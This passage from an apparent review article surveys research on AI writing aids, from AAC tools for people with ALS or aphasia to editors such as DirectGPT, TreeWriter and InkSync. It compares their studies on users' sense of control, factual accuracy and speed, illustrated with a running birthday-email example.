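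In the simulation, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for ordinary word prediction. KWickChat's higher figure of 71% doesn't show a greater saving, because it counts approximate sentences as successes.

Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move, used SpeakFaster with their eye-gaze keyboards and wrote 29 to 60% faster than with their usual method. Nineteen people without disabilities who tried it on a phone or similar device needed far fewer keystrokes, but wrote at about the same speed as with an ordinary smart keyboard. Checking suggestions takes time, so they mainly speed up writing for people whose keystrokes are slow. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *What I Think about When I Type about Talking*, likewise warn that the expected savings from word prediction often don't materialise.

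Other tools ask users for one more piece of information to narrow down what they mean. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) presents a tool for people with aphasia, a language disorder that can leave someone able to recall words but not build sentences. The user first chooses whether to make a request, ask a question or state a fact, then enters two to four keywords. The tool offers three simple sentences and can read them aloud. The keywords "Jonas", "café" and "Friday" could belong to an invitation, a question or a report about last week, and the user's first choice removes much of that doubt.

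Replying in time can matter more than the exact sentence. *It's Complicated* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure how quickly AAC users can respond and how often they get a turn in conversation. *Why So Serious?* (2024) describes tools for making jokes in time. In one of them, the user selects messages from the conversation and can add keywords, and the model suggests three funny comments. The model's instructions give the conversation priority over the keywords.

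*The AI That Tells a Joke With You*, from the University of Maryland College of Information, describes a scene in which an AAC user picks a generated line about a friend's "check engine" light and the group laughs. The user would have had more control if they had typed their own joke word by word, but the conversation would probably have moved on before they finished.

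## Which tools help a writer direct and correct the text?

SpeakFaster users can always get the sentence they want by spelling it out. Most people who type quickly wouldn't accept that much work, so most tools let the model choose the wording and let the writer intervene at certain points. Lee and colleagues describe writing tools along 35 dimensions, including whether a tool supports planning, drafting or revision, and whether the user or the system starts each exchange. A writer can decide what the text should contain before the model generates it, choose among continuations during drafting, or change a finished draft.

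Researchers judge these tools by whether people felt in control, whether the text contained what they wanted, or both. The two results often differ.

### Five ways of sharing the work

Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers and found five ways for people and models to produce a text together. They built a simple prototype of each and interviewed 16 people who had tried using them to summarise a news article.

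| What the user does | When | Effort | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets length and style, highlights what to include | Before | Little typing or thinking | Can choose what matters but can't edit the result |
| Picks one of three summaries | After | Very little | May have to take the least bad one |
| Edits a finished summary | After | Saves time for some, as much work as writing from scratch for others | Can change anything |
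| Edits a sentence, then lets the model update the rest | During | Each update brings more text to check | One changed word may alter everything after it |
| Writes, with suggestions along the way | During | Slow and distracting | Has the final say, but not over when suggestions appear |

Most participants wanted to at least proofread the result. Some doubted they would dare to change it much, because a finished summary seemed authoritative.

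The researchers wrote the outputs in advance instead of using a real model, and in the last prototype one of them played the AI. The interviews therefore show how much control people felt or expected, but not whether a model would have given them the summary they wanted.

### Deciding before the text exists

*IGA* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduces a tool that lets writers mark where they want text and what kind. The writer types part of a sentence and inserts a tag such as "cause", "contrast", "description" or "idiom". With the "contrast" tag between "It was raining" and "trees", the model wrote "It was raining but still the trees were not wet". Any keywords the writer types stay in the sentence. The model is a version of GPT-2 trained on 1.2 million examples, most of them sentences in which a tag had replaced a stretch of text.

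Twelve computer science graduate students each wrote three stories: one alone, one with IGA, and one with an uncontrolled model that filled marked gaps but took no instructions about the kind of text. They kept 69% of the uncontrolled model's words and about 87% of IGA's. Seven preferred IGA, four preferred the uncontrolled model because a single tag was simpler, and one preferred to write alone.

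IGA also included the uncontrolled tag. People who chose it kept 80% of the generated words, more than when it was the only option. Sun and colleagues suggest that people chose the tag when they had no particular plan, and so were easier to please.

The share of words users keep is better evidence of control than a rating, since people usually delete what they don't want. But a story has few facts that must be right, and a tag controls only the kind of text the model writes. In one of the paper's examples, the user put the "biography" tag after the name Oria, and the model made Oria a psychologist who studies human emotion. If the user put the same tag after Jonas's name, the model would probably invent a job for him too.

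A writer can plan a longer text with an outline. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that stores a document as a tree. Each branch holds an outline of the parts below it. The user can edit this outline, split it further or have the model expand it into paragraphs. Twelve students compared the editor with Google Docs and its built-in assistant, Gemini, which can insert text into a document or revise a selected passage. With each tool, they made six changes to a 4,000-word article and wrote an 800-word essay.

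Participants rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs, where the assistant sometimes put text in the wrong place or turned whole paragraphs into headings. TreeWriter could also distort ideas, and changed one participant's point about plagiarism to one about cheating. Zhang and colleagues report ratings and comments but no check of whether the finished texts matched what people had wanted, so the ratings measure only how much control people felt they had. Some participants found the tree too complicated for short documents. A list of the facts is enough of an outline for the birthday email.

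### Choosing while the text takes shape

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) tested a phone tool for building email replies from suggestions. Users said they felt in control of the content, and they felt more in control when they could choose from a list than when the text was generated automatically. They accepted about nine suggestions per email and typed nothing to refine nearly 80% of them. In 30% of the emails, they used only suggestions and made no edits afterwards.

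When people did edit the text on the tool's first screen, their most common edits were removing something (25 times), adding information (11) and changing details (8). Unwanted text seems to have bothered them more often than missing facts. But a reply is an easier case than most, because the email it answers already contains many of the facts.

Suggestions are more useful when they concern what the writer is working on. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), people accepted suggestions they had requested more often than ones the AI offered unprompted, partly because a request usually concerned the passage they were working on.

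### Selecting a passage or moving a slider

In an ordinary chat, the user has to describe which part of a draft to change, and the model may also change other parts. *DirectGPT* (2023) lets the user select the part instead. The program sends the model the whole text with a blank in place of the selection, then puts the model's answer in the blank, so nothing outside the selection can change. A user could select the greeting to Jonas and ask for a warmer one, and the appointment would stay as it was. Unlike most methods that guarantee something about the text, this one works with a hosted model.

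Other tools let users adjust a quality by degrees:

- *Textoshop* (2024) borrows from drawing software. Users can resize a passage to shorten or lengthen it, and pick a tone much as they would pick a colour.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turn phrases in the prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter and "add a table" a switch. The program then adjusts the token probabilities to match the settings.
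- Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, find the sliders automatically. Their program has the model write 30 versions of a text and looks for up to three main ways in which the model's activations differ between them. A second model names each one, for example "formality", and moving the slider steers the model in that direction.

The table compares each tool with typed requests to the same model, which users of Textoshop could combine with editing by hand.

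| Tool | Users | Time per task, typed requests | Time per task, tool | Match with the goal (typed requests, then tool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectGPT | 12 | 1 min 57 s | 56 s | 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, rated by users |
| Textoshop | 12 | 3 min 19 s | 2 min 23 s | 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5, rated by users |
| DimSteer | 16 | 5 min 43 s | 3 min 13 s | 5 and 6 out of 7, rated by users (no reliable difference) |
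| Prompt phrases as controls | 12 | Up to 15 min | Up to 15 min | 3.3 and 3.6 out of 4 goals met, judged by others |

The tools saved time in the first three studies, but users judged their own success. The DirectGPT figures also include code and images, and for text alone the gain in closeness to the target was larger, at 1.6 points.

Only the study of prompt phrases had people other than the participants check the texts, without knowing which method had produced them. Typed prompts met 83% of the goals, and the controls raised this to 90%. Participants' sense of control rose much more, from 4.1 to 6.3 out of 7. The controls evidently helped, but judging them only by how participants felt would overstate the improvement in the texts.

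Sliders can also help writers find changes they want but couldn't have put into words. All 16 DimSteer users said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and found a slider called "dissonance". Users were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described, rating this at 4.5 out of 7.

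People can gain control over a text without feeling that it is theirs. In *Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), people took 56 seconds to change the length of a text with finger gestures and 135 seconds in a chat, and they felt more in control with the gestures. Many still didn't see themselves as the text's author, which is unsurprising since the researchers had supplied it.

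### Accepting and rejecting edits

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 professionals in the United States, about 80% of whom used a chat assistant for editing. When the assistant returned a new version of their document, most had to find the differences themselves and copy the parts they liked into their own draft by hand, while 17% said they used the whole version.

InkSync is an editor in which GPT-4 returns a list of edits instead of a new version of the text. Each edit contains the exact words to replace and their replacement. If those words aren't in the draft, the program discards the edit. Otherwise it underlines the passage, shows deletions and additions in colour, and waits for the user to accept or dismiss the change.

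In the first experiment, 52 people had five minutes to improve a travel agency's sales email. They had to correct errors and informal phrases, and add suggestions that suited the customer and destination. Each person tried three of six versions of the editor.

| Version | Errors and informal phrases left | Tailored suggestions | "I felt in control", from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
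| Plain chat | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Automatic corrections | 7.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Requests about selected passages | 12.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Chat that proposes edits in the text | 11.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| All the editing tools together | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

People with all the tools produced the best emails overall. When the AI proposed edits in the text instead of answering in a plain chat, results were slightly better on both goals, but the difference could be due to chance. People's ratings of control barely reflected these differences. Those without AI felt as much in control as anyone, although they left the most errors and added few suggestions.

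Laban and colleagues then checked 200 of the emails for false statements and found a major one in at least 12% of them. The rate was about 15% when people could make requests to the model and 6% when they couldn't.

InkSync warns the user when an edit adds information that wasn't in the draft. GPT-4 labels whether each of its own edits does this, and its labels matched a manual check for 97.5% of 200 edits. The user can also click to get suggested web searches for checking the new information.

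In a second experiment with 35 people, the researchers had the model deliberately include errors in about half of its edits. Participants kept 23% of the inaccurate edits out of the text when they had no warnings, and 44% when they had warnings and searches. When a participant later reviewed an email written with warnings and searches, writing and review together caught 73% of the inaccurate edits.

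These warnings are designed to catch false statements about the world, but they would also help a writer who wants nothing added. If an edit added text telling Jonas that the café opens at 7, the writer should see a warning. But an edit that removes the café's name wouldn't trigger one, because it adds no information.

Many people accept edits without reading them closely. Zhang and colleagues saw this with TreeWriter, even though users had to confirm each change. In the study of slanted assistants, Bhat and colleagues describe accepting a suggestion as the easiest option. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examines whether having to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting a suggestion helps, and sorts the reasons people gave. People who rejected a suggestion usually named a specific fault, such as a factual error or a poor fit with the topic, while those who accepted one often gave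 only vague approval.

### The birthday email in four steps

The writer **lists the facts**: the day, time and place, and that the meeting is already arranged. An experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the list should be complete. In it, 81 people wrote notes for personal texts such as wedding vows, then edited the drafts a model produced from those notes. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts, in one case changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". The notes could be as short as 30 characters, while a draft of wedding vows had about 150 words, so the model sometimes had to make up a lot.

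The writer can type the email's sentence about the appointment and have the model write the rest around it. In interviews about a tool for supporting people with mental health problems online, *PeerPen* (2026) found that users felt more ownership when they wrote first and the system revised. Two users who edited the system's text saw their role as cleaning up after it. This evidence doesn't show whether users' messages were better.

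**The writer can check the draft against a list of facts.** A text search finds exact details such as "Ludmila" and "13 March". For the other facts, the writer can compare the draft with the list or ask a second model one question at a time, such as "Does the email say that the meeting is already arranged?" Asking a single question about the whole draft is riskier, because judge models approved more changes in meaning when they had no checklist. The writer then rereads the draft for anything that isn't on the list.

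DirectGPT lets a writer correct one part of a text at a time. If the greeting is too stiff, the writer selects only the greeting and asks for a new one. The rest stays the same, whereas repeated edits to a whole document tend to damage it. The writer still has to read each edit before accepting it.

None of these studies tested all four steps together, so it's uncertain how much they would add to one another.

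### When writing it oneself is easier

InkSync users spent an average of 44 seconds verifying an edit with a web search. At that rate, four checks take nearly three minutes, longer than the phone users needed on average to type a whole text. Comparing a draft with one's own list is much quicker, but there is little time to save on a text this short.

A poorly designed tool can slow a writer down compared with using no tool. In the first InkSync experiment, people with the plain chat changed their emails more slowly than people without AI, probably because they had to divide their attention between the chat and the draft. One person Cheng and colleagues interviewed thought editing a finished summary would take as much work as writing one, because they would want to rewrite everything in their own words.

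Controls also take effort to learn and use. Eight of the 12 people who tried turning prompt phrases into controls often preferred a plain prompt for simple, well-defined tasks. The controls suited writing where the content was fixed but the tone needed several attempts.

Editing a draft can still be easier than starting from nothing. Baumler and colleagues had 81 people write wedding vows and similar texts, both alone and by editing a model's draft. The participants found writing alone somewhat more demanding. Afterwards, 58 said they would rather edit a draft in future, 20 would rather write alone and three would use the draft as it was. The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own, as measured by a program, but the participants thought these texts sounded just as much like them as the ones they had written alone.

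*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports that how much control people want depends on how much time they have, how important the task is, how confident they are in their writing and how much they trust the AI. Writers want to do the planning themselves when a text mainly has to convey content, and care more about controlling the wording and revision when style matters most.

Some writers want the model to surprise them, and a detailed plan can prevent that. But a suggestion that surprises one writer may be familiar to many others. In the travel emails, people who couldn't make requests to the model added fewer recommendations, but a larger share of their recommendations appeared in nobody else's email.
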